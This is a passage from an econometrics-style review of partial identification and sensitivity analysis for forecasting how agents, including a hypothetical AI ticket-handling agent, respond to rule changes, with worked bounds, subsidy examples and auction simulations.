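Scheid and colleagues allow infinitely many types, each with its own logit choices. Each end of the interval is then the solution of a linear program over all possible distributions of types. If the logs impose $r$ restrictions, a mixture of at most $r+2$ types can produce any value in the interval, which keeps the search manageable. Searching only a fixed grid of types may miss the extreme cases and give an interval that is too narrow. Scheid and colleagues also give conditions under which the estimated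 ends have valid confidence intervals, so a report can show sampling error as well as the range of outcomes the logs leave open. Their framework can include sequences of decisions, although agents that plan ahead raise further problems.

### The ticket agent's interval

The swap of the two teams changes what the paths lead to and leaves the list of paths alone, so the analyst needs to say what the agent values about each path. Let $w$ be the agent's pay for using the fast path and $1-w$ its pay for closing a ticket the same day. Before the swap, the fast path earned both and review earned neither, a gap of 1 whatever the value of $w$. After the swap, the fast path earns $w$ and review earns $1-w$. The new log odds are therefore $2w-1$, and the fast path's share is

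$$P(\text{fast}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-1)}}.$$

The analyst can now add assumptions in order of strength:

| Assumptions | Fast share after the swap |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% |
| Logit choice, any $w$ | Anything strictly between 0 and 100% |
| Logit choice, $w$ between 0 and 1 | 27% to 73% |
| Logit choice, $w$ between 0 and ½ | 27% to 50% |
| Logit choice, $w$ = 1 | 73% |
| Logit choice, $w$ = 0 | 27% |

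Without limits on $w$, logit choice excludes only 0% and 100%, even if the reward is unchanged and the agent knows about the swap. With them, it gives a narrower range. The ceiling of 73% comes from $w \le 1$, the earlier shape restriction that the agent never prefers late closing. The floor of 27% comes from $w \ge 0$, which means that the agent does not dislike the fast path for its own sake. Lowering the ceiling to 50% requires assuming that same-day closing matters to the agent at least as much as the path does.

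None of these limits comes from the logs. An operator might defend the 73% ceiling by pointing to a system prompt that asks for quick resolutions. To defend the 50% ceiling, the operator would have to make a claim about relative importance, which is harder to support. The last two rows are forecasts from the recovery approach, and each assumes an exact value of $w$.

The 73% ceiling does not depend on the logit model. One application in Manski's 2007 paper assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an option's attributes and lets the weights vary in any way across the population. Here, each ticket has its own weights on the path and on speed. Suppose the weight on speed is never negative. On 27% of tickets the agent chose review even though it was slower, so it would still choose review on those tickets once review became faster. That leaves at most 73% for the fast path.

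The 27% floor is harder to keep without logit. If the agent also never disliked the fast path, then under the old rules the fast path was at least as good on both counts for every ticket, and the agent had no reason to choose review. Under logit, the analyst can attribute the agent's review choices to randomness. Without logit, the analyst has to drop one of the two assumptions, and keeping the one about speed leaves an interval from 0 to 73%. The analyst can also relax logit more gradually by letting choices depart from it by a stated amount.

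### Whether wide bounds are useful

The main objection to this approach is that valid bounds are often too wide to act on. This objection predates Manski's programme. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a worst-case calculation for surveys in which some people do not respond. Manski recounts that by 1977 Cochran had concluded that the errors it gave were too large to be useful.

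The problem is worst when the analyst wants to compare two options. With a yes-or-no outcome, the worst-case bounds on the difference between treating everyone and treating no one always have a width of 1. Each case is observed under only one of the two options, so the shares of unobserved outcomes add up to 100%. In a job-training example from the tutorial *Introduction to Partial Identification*, the true effect on employment is 0.27, but the bounds run from −0.298 to 0.702. The tutorial calls these bounds too wide for decisions because they do not show whether training helps. Without further assumptions, no data of this kind can show whether a treatment helps, because an interval of width 1 for such a difference always includes zero.

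Those who prefer a point estimate can also appeal to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that scientists have to choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, using criteria such as simplicity, even if the choice is partly arbitrary. Manski replies that Friedman never considered reporting predictions under all the plausible hypotheses. Manski also sees no good reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simplicity would not identify the ticket agent's reward anyway, because a reward for using one path is about as simple as a reward for closing tickets quickly.

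Manski replies more broadly that a point estimate is just as uncertain but hides the assumption that made it look exact. He calls the result "incredible certitude". One form is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions, as with the 73% and the 27% for the ticket agent. A reader who saw only one of those forecasts, with a small standard error, would have no reason to suspect the other.

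Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, shows that a point estimate can hide a wide range of possible values. Residents of the southern Appalachians were surveyed about programmes to repair acid-rain damage to streams, forests and bird populations. A mixed logit model, which lets tastes vary between households, put average household willingness to pay for one set of improvements at $49. Banzhaf's method, which does not specify a formula for utility or a distribution for the random errors, gave a range of $44 to $210. If the programme cost $100 per household, it would fail a cost-benefit test based on the point estimate, but the bounds would leave the decision open.

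Banzhaf's range also needed an assumption. If the random errors can be any size, every utility function fits the survey and the bounds are infinite, so Banzhaf chose the model with the smallest errors. This is a substantive choice, but it has some support in the data, since 97% of the answers fit without any error.

Wide bounds can still be enough to make some decisions. If the team behind the fast path can handle 75% of all tickets, an interval of 27% to 73% shows that the swap will not overload it. This conclusion depends only on the 73% upper bound, so the operator needs to assume only that the agent does not prefer late closing.

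When the interval does not settle a decision, Manski recommends criteria such as minimax regret, which picks the plan with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best plan in hindsight. Suppose the operator must staff the fast path in advance, and each percentage point of idle capacity costs $1,000 while each point of shortage costs $3,000. Planning for a share of 27% loses $138,000 if the share turns out to be 73%, and planning for 73% loses $46,000 if it turns out to be 27%. The minimax-regret plan is 61.5%, which loses at most $34,500, whether the share turns out to be 27% or 73%. The operator can calculate this plan without deciding which reward function is correct.

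The plan still depends on the interval being correct. If the agent dislikes the fast path and used it only because it was quick, $w$ is negative. At $w=-1$, the fast path's share after the swap would be 5%, and the operator would lose $56,500, well above the supposed maximum. Bounds make this risk easier to find than a point estimate does, because the operator can see that the 27% floor assumes $w \ge 0$ and check whether any evidence supports that.

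## Bounds for agents that plan ahead

The ticket agent's interval of 27% to 73% comes from one unknown number, $w$, its reward for using the fast path. An agent that plans across many states has far more unknowns, because the logs leave one number, $c(s)$, undetermined in each state. For some rule changes, every reward function that fits the logs still gives the same forecast, and the analyst can check for this before computing any bounds.

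### Which rule changes need the missing numbers

Suppose the operator subtracts one unit of reward each time the ticket agent uses the fast path. The agent then earns $w-1$ for using the path and $1-w$ for closing the ticket the same day. The total is 0, the same as for review, so the fast share is 50% for every value of $w$.

Suppose the operator instead halves the agent's reward for using the fast path. That path then yields $w/2+(1-w)$, or $1-w/2$. If $w$ is 0, there was nothing to halve and the share stays at 73%. If $w$ is 1, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the share falls to 62%. An analyst who assumes only that $w$ lies between 0 and 1 has to report a range of 62% to 73%.

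The same argument works for an agent with many states. Any two rewards that fit the logs differ by $c(s)-\gamma E[c(s')\mid s,a]$, a term that has no effect on behaviour under the old transitions. If the operator adds the same known amounts to both rewards, their difference stays the same, so they still lead to the same behaviour. If the operator multiplies every payoff by the same number $\lambda$, $\lambda c$ replaces $c$ in the difference, and the forecasts still agree. Multiplying only some of the payoffs generally destroys that form, as does changing the transitions, for example by swapping the two teams.

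Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues prove that, among changes that rescale, mix or add to payoffs, only three leave the response point-identified whatever the transition probabilities are: adding known amounts, multiplying every payoff by the same number, and raising every payoff equally, which has no effect on behaviour. For any other change of this kind, the analyst has to check a condition on the transition probabilities, which usually doesn't hold.

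| Rule change | Do the logs determine the response? | Ticket agent, with $w$ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add known amounts to payoffs | Yes | Charge 1 unit for the fast path: 50% fast |
| Multiply all payoffs by one number | Yes | Halve all pay: 62% fast |
| Remove an action | Yes, if transitions stay the same | Withdraw the fast path: 0% fast |
| Multiply some payoffs | Only in special cases | Halve pay for using the fast path: 62% to 73% fast |
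| Change what actions lead to | Only in special cases | Swap the teams' speeds: 27% to 73% fast |
| Add an action | Only if it is a mixture of existing ones | Add a path that picks one of the others by coin toss: 31% use it |

The coin-toss path is predictable because its value is halfway between the values of the other two for every $w$, but a path to an engineer has no such relation to the existing paths. Removing an action also removes some states if the agent's state includes its previous action, and the forecast may then depend on which states the agent reaches instead.

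An analyst who can defend a formula for the reward can predict how an agent would respond to some changes in transitions. Suppose a firm's payoff depends on market conditions only through measured profits, and the rest of the payoff is a fixed cost. The analyst can then identify from the firm's choices how strongly it responds to profits, even if the fixed cost is unknown. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show that this is enough to predict the firm's response to more volatile demand, which it cannot influence. They find that most published simulations of this kind use such a formula, so their predictions are identified if the formula is correct.

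The results above concern a single agent. In *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) report that when several players respond to one another, even a known additive payoff change can have an unidentified effect. A penalty on one player changes its behaviour, which alters what the other players' actions lead to, so for them the penalty acts like a change in transitions. An operator with two agents working the same queue would therefore need bounds on the effect of a penalty, even if the same penalty would have a single predictable effect on one agent working alone. Logs of an agent working with many different partners would not be enough to solve this. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, prove that, without restrictions on the payoffs, observing a player against any number of rival policies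 leaves at least one free parameter per state if the transition law stays the same.

### When the size of a penalty is known

The 50% forecast requires knowing the penalty's size in units of reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues count a payoff change as known only if the analyst can specify it before estimating the model. A $10 fine qualifies only if the analyst also knows how many dollars one unit of reward is worth to the agent. If that figure could be anywhere from $5 to $20, the fine amounts to between 0.5 and 2 units, and the fast share lies between 27% and 62%, whatever the value of $w$.

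Money is naturally part of a firm's payoff, and revenue data can help establish the exchange rate between the two. A language model that handles tickets does not spend the money, so the rate has to come from evidence about how it responds to fines. An instruction to avoid the fast path where possible does not even have a stated size to convert.

Percentage changes pose a different problem, because the logs may not determine the amount the percentage applies to. In John Rust's bus-engine model, raising the cost of replacing an engine by a known amount has a predictable effect, but Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show that the effect of a 10% increase is not identified without further restrictions on costs.

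Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares this with temperature. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins, because the percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero. Under the general test Gao proposes, a prediction is independent of a normalisation only if it is the same for every set of unknowns that the normalisation treats as equivalent. For the ticket agent, the predicted effect of a one-unit penalty passes this test, but the predicted effect of halving the reward for the fast path does not.

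### From logs to an interval

For predictions that fail the test, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (April 2026) compute the range of outcomes without first choosing a reward. Their method begins with the recovery formula from the earlier derivation, written for all states at once. Let $r_a$ be the list of rewards for action $a$ in each of the $X$ states, $\pi_a$ the list of its choice probabilities, and $F_a$ the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes it. Then

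$$r_a = \ln \pi_a + (I-\gamma F_a)V,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula also holds for a reference action $J$, which the analyst can choose freely. Solving that version for $V$ and substituting the result gives

$$r_a = M_a r_J + \ln \pi_a - M_a \ln \pi_J, \qquad M_a=(I-\gamma F_a)(I-\gamma F_J)^{-1}.$$

The choice probabilities and the transitions come from the logs, and the analyst supplies $\gamma$. These give a set of linear equations relating the rewards for $J$ to the rewards for the other actions. As before, the logs leave one number per state undetermined, so $X$ more equations are needed to determine the rewards.

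The ticket agent has three states: a new ticket, a ticket closed the same day and a ticket closed later. It has four unknown rewards, one for each path and one for each way of closing. Its logs give one equation:

$$r(\text{fast})+r(\text{same day})-r(\text{review})-r(\text{later})=1.$$

Three equations are missing, one per state. Setting the rewards for review and late closing to zero supplied two, and $w$ is the remaining free parameter.

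The analyst next adds whatever restrictions seem credible. An equality, such as a zero payoff for staying out of a market, supplies one of the missing equations. An inequality, such as a cost that cannot be negative, only rules out some rewards. The remaining rewards form a shape with flat sides, called a polyhedron. For the ticket agent, this is the line segment from $w=0$ to $w=1$.

The rule change then enters as $\tilde r = Hr+g$, where $g$ contains known additions and $H$ rescales, mixes or removes payoffs. Transitions may change as well. Each reward in the polyhedron leads to exactly one set of choice probabilities under the new rules. To find out how many ways these probabilities can vary, the analyst computes the rank of

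$$C=\begin{bmatrix} I & -\tilde M \end{bmatrix} H \begin{bmatrix} M \\ I \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $M$ stacks the matrices $M_a$ for all actions except $J$, and $\tilde M$ is the same stack under the new rules. The rightmost matrix maps a change in the missing numbers to a change in all the rewards that keeps them consistent with the logs. $H$ applies the rule change to those reward changes. The leftmost matrix removes any part that cannot affect behaviour under the new rules. The rank of $C$ is the number of independent directions left.

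If the rank is zero, the forecast is point-identified. With a known penalty, $H=I$ and $\tilde M=M$, so $C=M-M=0$, which is the earlier result in matrix form. Equality restrictions can lower the rank, and with $d$ independent equalities the rank cannot exceed $X-d$. Inequalities do not change the rank, but they can narrow the range in each direction.

Many rule changes affect only a few rewards, which keeps the rank small. If an operator rescales the reward for one action in 3 of 1,000 states, the new behaviour can vary in at most 3 directions. If a formula with a few parameters describes the reward and the rule change alters one parameter, the new behaviour can vary in at most one direction.

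A low rank does not guarantee a narrow interval. For the ticket agent, halving the reward for the fast path and swapping the teams both have a rank of 1, but the interval is 11 percentage points wide for the first change and 46 for the second.

To get the bounds themselves, the analyst chooses an outcome of interest, $\theta$, such as the fast path's share or an average over the long run. A solver searches for the reward $r$ and the new choice probabilities $\tilde p$ that make $\theta$ as small as possible, and then for those that make it as large as possible. In both searches, three conditions must hold:

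- $r$ satisfies the equations from the logs;
- $r$ satisfies the added restrictions;
- $\tilde p$ is the optimal behaviour for $r$ under the new rules.

For the ticket agent after the swap, searching over $w$ between 0 and 1 gives bounds of 27% and 73%. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues prove that the possible values of $\theta$ form an interval when $\theta$ is a single number that varies continuously with $r$ and $\tilde p$. The bounds are sharp, so the two searches find the full range of possible values.

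The searches are feasible for models of realistic size. Rust's bus model has 90 states and two actions, so the search covers 180 rewards and 90 new choice probabilities. Standard software can handle such problems if the analyst supplies the derivatives of $\theta$. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues provide a randomised search for cases where the derivatives would take too much computation. They also construct confidence intervals by repeating the calculation on small random subsets of the data, because the estimated choice probabilities and transitions have sampling error.

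### A subsidy that shortens firms' stay in a market

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues first apply the method to an invented firm, for which they know the true answer. Each period, the firm decides whether to be active in a market where demand is low or high. The state consists of the level of demand and whether the firm was active in the previous period, so there are four states. An active firm earns a variable profit of 2 when demand is low and 4 when it is high, and pays a fixed cost of 0.5. Entering the market costs 5. A firm that leaves recovers a scrap value of 4.5, for example by selling equipment.

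The government then starts paying 20% of the entry cost. More firms enter, but firms also leave more readily because re-entering is cheaper. On balance, the long-run probability of being active falls by 0.064.

An analyst who sees the firm's choices and variable profits, but not its other costs or its scrap value, can add restrictions in three stages. The sign restrictions set the payoff of staying out to zero and rule out negative entry and fixed costs. The profit restrictions require that an active firm earns more when demand is high, and that the cost of entry is at least what the firm earns in its first period and at most what it could expect to earn by staying forever. The last restriction is that the scrap value is the same at low and high demand.

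| Long-run effect of the subsidy | True value | Sign restrictions | Plus profit restrictions | Plus constant scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being active | −0.064 | −0.124 to 0 | −0.124 to −0.034 | −0.124 to −0.042 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.088 | −0.174 to 0 | −0.174 to −0.047 | −0.174 to −0.057 |
| Value of the firm | 0.951 | 0 to 1.823 | 0.449 to 1.823 | 0.639 to 1.823 |

The sign restrictions are enough to show that the subsidy does not increase the firm's time in the market, though it might have no effect. With the profit restrictions, the analyst can conclude that the subsidy reduces that time. A constant scrap value supplies another missing equation and reduces the set of possible rewards from two dimensions to one, but it hardly narrows the bounds on these outcomes.

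The interval is wide because the subsidy is a percentage of the entry cost, which the logs do not determine on its own. The logs determine the entry cost minus the scrap value, which is 0.5, and the scrap value plus the discounted total of all future fixed costs, which is 9.5 with this example's discount factor of 0.9. If costs do not vary with demand, the sign restrictions therefore allow an entry cost anywhere from 0 to 10. The subsidy could then be worth anything from 0 to 2 units, and its true worth is 1. If the government had instead announced a payment of 1 unit, the same logs would have been enough to predict its effect exactly.

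### What a conventional zero does to the forecast

If the scrap value is set to zero, as is conventional, the entry cost in this example would have to be 0.5 and the fixed cost 0.95 to fit the firm's behaviour. Even with low demand, a new entrant would then make $2-0.95=1.05$ in its first period, more than twice its entry cost. This contradicts the profit restrictions, so an analyst who accepts them must reject the zero scrap value, which the sign restrictions alone would not rule out.

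The zero would also change the forecast, because a 20% subsidy on an entry cost of 0.5 is worth only 0.1 units, a tenth of the true amount. The other common convention sets the fixed cost to zero, which raises the entry cost to 10 and makes the subsidy worth 2 units, twice the true amount. Both versions of the model reproduce the firm's original behaviour perfectly.

In other markets, the predicted effect can have the wrong sign. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues point out that assuming that scrap value is zero can make the estimated entry cost negative, if a firm can sell its assets for more than it cost to enter. A subsidy that removes 20% of a negative cost makes entry more expensive, so the model predicts the opposite of the true response.

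Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, produce a reversal by changing transitions instead. In their simulated retail industry, a shop has to own land, so its entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value all rise with the price of land. They replace the process that generates land prices with one that has a lower average, so at any current price, firms expect cheaper land in future than they did before. Potential entrants have more reason to wait, and existing shops have more reason to sell before the price drops, so the true probabilities of entering and of staying fall at every land price.

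A model that sets the scrap value to zero predicts that firms become more likely to enter and to stay if land will be cheaper in future. The model leaves out the resale value of land, so it explains exits by a fixed cost that rises steeply with land prices. Cheaper land then appears to make running a shop cheaper. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove that normalisations like setting the scrap value to zero cause no bias when the rule change adds a known amount to payoffs, because the logs already determine that response.

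Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues found the same pattern in real data on American farmland. An earlier model of whether landowners plant crops had set some costs of switching between uses to zero. They rejected those zeros using farmland resale prices, which gave separate evidence of the value of owning a field. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, which is an identified prediction. For an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, the two models predicted changes in opposite directions, and the logs do not determine which is right.

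### Ranking export subsidies

The method has been applied to real data from 64 Colombian knitting mills, observed every year from 1981 to 1991 (704 observations). Das, Roberts and Tybout had used the same data in 2007 to compare three export subsidies: 2% of export revenue, 28% of the fixed costs of exporting, and 25% of the cost of starting to export. They ranked the policies by the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy. The revenue subsidy came first, the fixed-cost subsidy second and the entry-cost subsidy last.

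That ranking relied on the assumptions that scrap value is zero and that entry and fixed costs do not vary with exchange rates or demand. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues dropped these assumptions and applied the same three stages of restrictions as in the entry example. The table gives the estimated bounds on the benefit–cost ratio, with 90% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Subsidy | Sign restrictions | Plus profit restrictions | Plus constant scrap value |
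|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) |
| Fixed costs | 11.63 to 17.12 (10.96 to 19.14) | 11.73 to 13.34 (10.97 to 14.66) | 11.92 to 12.61 (11.01 to 13.67) |
| Entry costs | 6.06 to 13.19 (4.91 to 14.04) | 7.86 to 12.87 (5.73 to 13.98) | 8.88 to 9.36 (4.96 to 13.58) |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate throughout because the data include export revenue, so two per cent of it is a known addition to the payoff. The other subsidies are percentages of costs that nobody observed, and those costs affect both how firms respond and how much the government pays.

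With only the sign restrictions, the fixed-cost subsidy might do better or worse than the revenue subsidy. The profit restrictions limit how large fixed costs can be, which lowers the fixed-cost subsidy's upper bound to 13.34. The estimated bounds then rank the revenue subsidy best of the three policies, but the intervals for the other two still overlap, so the bounds don't show which of those is better.

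The full 2007 ranking still holds if the scrap value does not vary with exchange rates or demand, even if it is not zero. If it can vary, firms with low export revenue might have high scrap values. An entry subsidy could then lead these firms to enter and leave repeatedly, while firms with high revenue stayed in the export market for longer. That would raise export revenue per peso and could make the entry subsidy better than the fixed-cost subsidy. A constant scrap value rules this out and lowers the upper bound for the entry subsidy from 12.87 to 9.36. A government that wanted to rely on the full ranking would therefore need evidence about what firms recover when they stop exporting.

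Sampling error weakens even the part of the ranking that the bounds support. With all the restrictions in place, the confidence interval for the entry subsidy runs from 4.96 to 13.58, which is far wider than its estimated bounds and overlaps the intervals for both other policies. A sample of 64 firms is too small for these intervals to separate the policies, though the overlap does not show that the policies are equally good. Data on more firms would narrow the intervals but would not reveal whether scrap values vary.

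### What the method still assumes

The analyst must observe every lasting feature of the situation that affects the agent's payoffs. Any remaining influences must be random bonuses drawn independently for each decision. Aguirregabiria and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in most studies of industries. In two of the studies they review, leaving out persistent differences between markets made the effect of competition on profits look much weaker than it was.

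This difficulty is acute for a language-model agent, because its choice can depend on anything in its input. Suppose an analyst records only each ticket's category and the queue length, but the agent also responds to how angry the customer sounds. The estimated choice probabilities then average over calm and angry customers, so a rule change that alters the mix of customers will also alter the average. The bounds can allow for a limited number of hidden types, but only if the analyst can first estimate the choice probabilities for each type.

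Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues also take the discount factor as known in their main analysis, although choice data alone cannot determine it. The discount factor matters even for a penalty of known size if the penalty comes later. Suppose the operator penalizes the ticket agent by one unit ten steps after each use of the fast path. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 0.35 units when the agent chooses, and the fast share falls to 66%. With 0.7, it counts as only 0.03 units and the share stays at about 73%. Economists can use conventional, if doubtful, values, but there is no established value for AI agents.

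The main analysis also takes the distribution of the random bonuses as known. An analyst can instead let it vary around the assumed distribution, as Christensen and Connault do in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019). Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues describe how to extend their searches to an unknown discount factor and distribution, but this makes the computation harder.

Finally, the method assumes that the agent optimises under both the old and new rules, with correct expectations about what its actions lead to. The logs alone are not enough to test this assumption, because the recovery formula produces rewards that fit any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Any rejection must therefore come from the added restrictions. An agent that used the fast path for 73% of tickets out of habit would leave the same logs as the optimising ticket agent. After a one-unit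 penalty, it would still use the fast path 73% of the time, but the method's point-identified forecast would be 50%.

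## The case for relaxing a standard model by a stated amount

An agent that acts out of habit completely violates the model behind the bounds. Most agents would probably violate it only slightly, because their choices would roughly follow the logit formula. Researchers who do sensitivity analysis therefore keep a precise model as a reference, state a limit on its error, called a sensitivity parameter, and report how the forecast widens as that limit is raised.

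### Breakdown points

Suppose the operator can defend the assumption that $w$, the ticket agent's reward for using the fast path, is at most ¼. Under the logit model, after the two teams swap speeds, the new log odds of the fast path, $2w-1$, are between −1 and −0.5, so the agent uses the fast path 27% to 38% of the time. The operator wants to rely only on the conclusion that the agent will use the fast path less than half the time.

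Now let the true log odds differ from the model's by up to $t$ in either direction:

| Largest error in log odds, $t$ | Fast share after the swap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% to 38% |
| 0.25 | 22% to 44% |
| 0.5 | 18% to 50% |
| 1 | 12% to 62% |

The conclusion holds for any $t$ below 0.5. At 0.5 the share could reach exactly half, so 0.5 is the breakdown point, the smallest error at which the conclusion no longer holds. The two paths are one unit apart in the logs, so an influence missing from the model would have to be worth half of that gap to overturn the conclusion. The stronger claim that the share will be under 40% has a breakdown point of only 0.09.

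Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, describe this as reversing the usual order of analysis, because the analyst starts from a conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that support it. They trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski and extend it to cases where two assumptions may fail at once, so that the breakdown point becomes a curve, the breakdown frontier. If the ticket agent's $w$ can be as high as $k$, the conclusion holds when the error $t$ is below $1-2k$. Someone who thinks $k$ should be 0.4 rather than ¼ can see that the limit on the error is then only 0.2.

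Masten and Poirier apply this to the effect of having been a child soldier on later wages in northern Uganda. One assumption is that who became a soldier was as good as random, given the characteristics in the data. The other is that people would hold the same place in the wage ranking whether or not they had served. Sufficiently weak conclusions still hold if both assumptions fail to some degree. Some stronger conclusions are fairly robust to changes in the ranking but not necessarily to non-random selection.

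A breakdown point is a single number even when the forecast is an interval, so an analyst can attach an ordinary margin of error to it. With 1,000 logged tickets, the lower 95% confidence limit for the ticket agent's breakdown point is about 0.38. Reporting the breakdown point also avoids the complaint that bounds are too wide to be useful, because the analyst replaces the interval with the largest error under which a conclusion still holds.

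### Varying the random bonuses

A limit on the error in log odds does not identify which assumption failed. The economists' version of the logit model assumes that the agent optimises exactly and receives random bonuses that follow a Gumbel distribution. Economists usually choose this distribution because it makes the formulas simple. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault relax only this assumption. The agent still optimises, but its bonuses may follow any distribution $F$ within a set distance $\delta$ of the assumed distribution $F_*$. One measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

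$$D(F\,\|\,F_*)=\int \ln\!\left(\frac{dF}{dF_*}\right)dF \;\le\; \delta.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as $F$ puts more weight on bonuses that are rare under $F_*$.

The analyst searches over these distributions and the model's rewards for the lowest and highest forecasts. Every candidate has to reproduce the logged choice probabilities and satisfy the equations for the agent's values under both the old and new rules. Each candidate uses the same distribution $F$ to recover the reward and to predict the new behaviour.

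The search covers infinitely many distributions, but for any given reward, a result from convex optimisation reduces it to a problem with one unknown per restriction plus two more, which standard software can solve. As $\delta$ grows, the interval approaches the sharp bounds that hold with no assumption about the distribution's shape.

For example, suppose the ticket agent pursues the speed reward ($w=0$), keep the gap between the paths at one unit, and let $x$ be the random bonus for review minus the bonus for the fast path. Before the swap, the agent uses the fast path whenever $x$ is below 1, which happens on 73% of tickets. After the swap, it does so only when $x$ is below −1. We can't tell from the logs what share of tickets that will be. It is 27% under logit, but with an arbitrary distribution it could be anything from 0 to 73%. With $\delta = 0.02$, the range is 19% to 35%, and with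 $\delta = 0.1$, it is 10% to 46%. At $\delta = 0.15$, we can no longer conclude that the share will be less than half.

Christensen and Connault make such numbers easier to interpret by comparing them with a shift in the average bonus. A shift of $\mu$ units corresponds to a $\delta$ of about $\mu^2/2$, so a $\delta$ of 0.15 corresponds to a shift of a little over half a unit.

The forecast for a penalty of known size also depends on the Gumbel assumption. After a one-unit penalty, the ticket agent uses the fast path when $x$ is below 0, and the logs do not show how often that happens. The point-identified forecast of 50% becomes a range of 0 to 73% if the distribution can have any shape.

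Christensen and Connault illustrate their method with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Demand can be high, medium or low. Entering costs 9 units, and the government offers a subsidy of 0.9. With Gumbel bonuses, the subsidy raises the chance that an inactive firm enters from 93.61% to 94.95% when demand is high, and from 87.48% to 90.27% when it is medium.

In both cases, the lower bound is the entry rate without the subsidy. The method therefore supports the conclusion that the subsidy does not reduce entry, whatever the shape of the distribution. The conclusion that it increases entry is fragile, because for high demand the lower bound falls to the no-subsidy rate at a $\delta$ of about 0.025, which corresponds to a shift in bonuses of only a quarter of the subsidy. The upper bound for high demand reaches 100% at a $\delta$ of about 0.15. For medium demand,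 both bounds stop changing at about 0.05, and the upper bound stays below 100%.

An approach that takes less computation is to measure how fast the forecast changes for very small errors and extrapolate to larger ones. For high demand, extrapolating to a $\delta$ of 0.15 gives a range of 89.5% to 100.4%. The top of that range is impossible, and the bottom is below the true lower bound.

In another simulated example, a tax discourages two firms from entering a market. Under a normal distribution of unobserved profits, the probability that exactly one firm enters falls from 75% to 14.3%. Under any distribution that has the same mean and fits the data, the probability after the tax is between 0 and 37.9%. The forecast that the tax would remove almost half of these monopolies therefore holds under all of these distributions, but the 14.3% figure depends heavily on assuming a normal one.

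### Letting agents fall short of optimal play

Peysakhovich and colleagues' method, robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction, relaxes the assumption that agents optimise. It applies to situations such as auctions, where each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Each agent has a type, which describes its preferences and private information. In an auction, a bidder's type is how much the item is worth to them, and the analyst sees the bids but not the types.

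The method works through an imaginary "revelation game" with one player for each logged action. No real agent plays it, and it serves only to organise the calculation. Each player reports a type and the action that it would take under the new rules. The analyst then calculates two regrets:

- The regret under the old rules is how much more an agent of the reported type could have earned by choosing a different action from the logged one, given how the others acted.
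- The regret under the new rules is how much more that agent could earn by changing its reported new action, given the new actions that the other players report.

A player's loss in the revelation game is the larger of its regret under the old rules and its regret under the new ones. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that the game has a single solution, the standard forecast, if the agents play optimally against one another under both sets of rules, only one set of types fits the logs, and the new rules have only one equilibrium.

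To relax these assumptions, the analyst accepts regrets of up to a tolerance $\epsilon$ and finds the lowest and highest outcomes, such as auction revenue, among the reports that meet it. These two values are the pessimistic and optimistic predictions. The tolerance covers small mistakes by the agents and small errors in the analyst's description of their payoffs, because an agent that perfectly pursues slightly different payoffs also appears to have a small regret.

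Finding the exact bounds is NP-hard, even with only two logged actions and one possible type for each, so no known algorithm can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. Peysakhovich and colleagues therefore use an approximation. For the pessimistic prediction, it starts from random reports and repeatedly replaces each player's report with the one that gives the lowest outcome, among those with acceptable regret against the other players' past reports. If the process converges, the result is a valid solution, and no single player can lower the outcome further with a change that stays strictly within the tolerance. But the process may never converge, and several simultaneous changes might lower the outcome further, so the computed interval can be too narrow.

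### Auctions, schools and votes

Peysakhovich and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. For auctions, they drew 1,000 bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and assigned each a bid of half its value, which is optimal in a first-price auction with two bidders. They then predicted revenue under other auction rules. A tolerance of 0.01, only 4% of the winner's average payoff of 0.25, produced revenue bounds much wider than the ordinary standard errors.

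Small mistakes cost each bidder little but can add up to a large change in revenue. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction bids $\Delta$ less than the item is worth to it. This changes the bidder's payoff only if the rival's bid falls in the gap, which happens with probability $\Delta$ if bids are evenly spread. The average loss in that case is $\Delta/2$, so the bidder's regret is $\Delta^2/2$. But if every bidder does the same, revenue falls by the full $\Delta$. A tolerance of $\epsilon$ therefore allows revenue to fall by $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon=0.01$ this is 0.14, compared with an expected revenue of 0.33. The same tolerance under the old rules also allows the logged bids to come from bidders with lower values, which reduces predicted revenue by a similar amount again.

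Peysakhovich and colleagues also found that the range of types they allowed at the start "mattered very much". When they permitted values above 1, the method assigned some bidders values well above 1. The analyst therefore has to defend this range as well as the tolerance.

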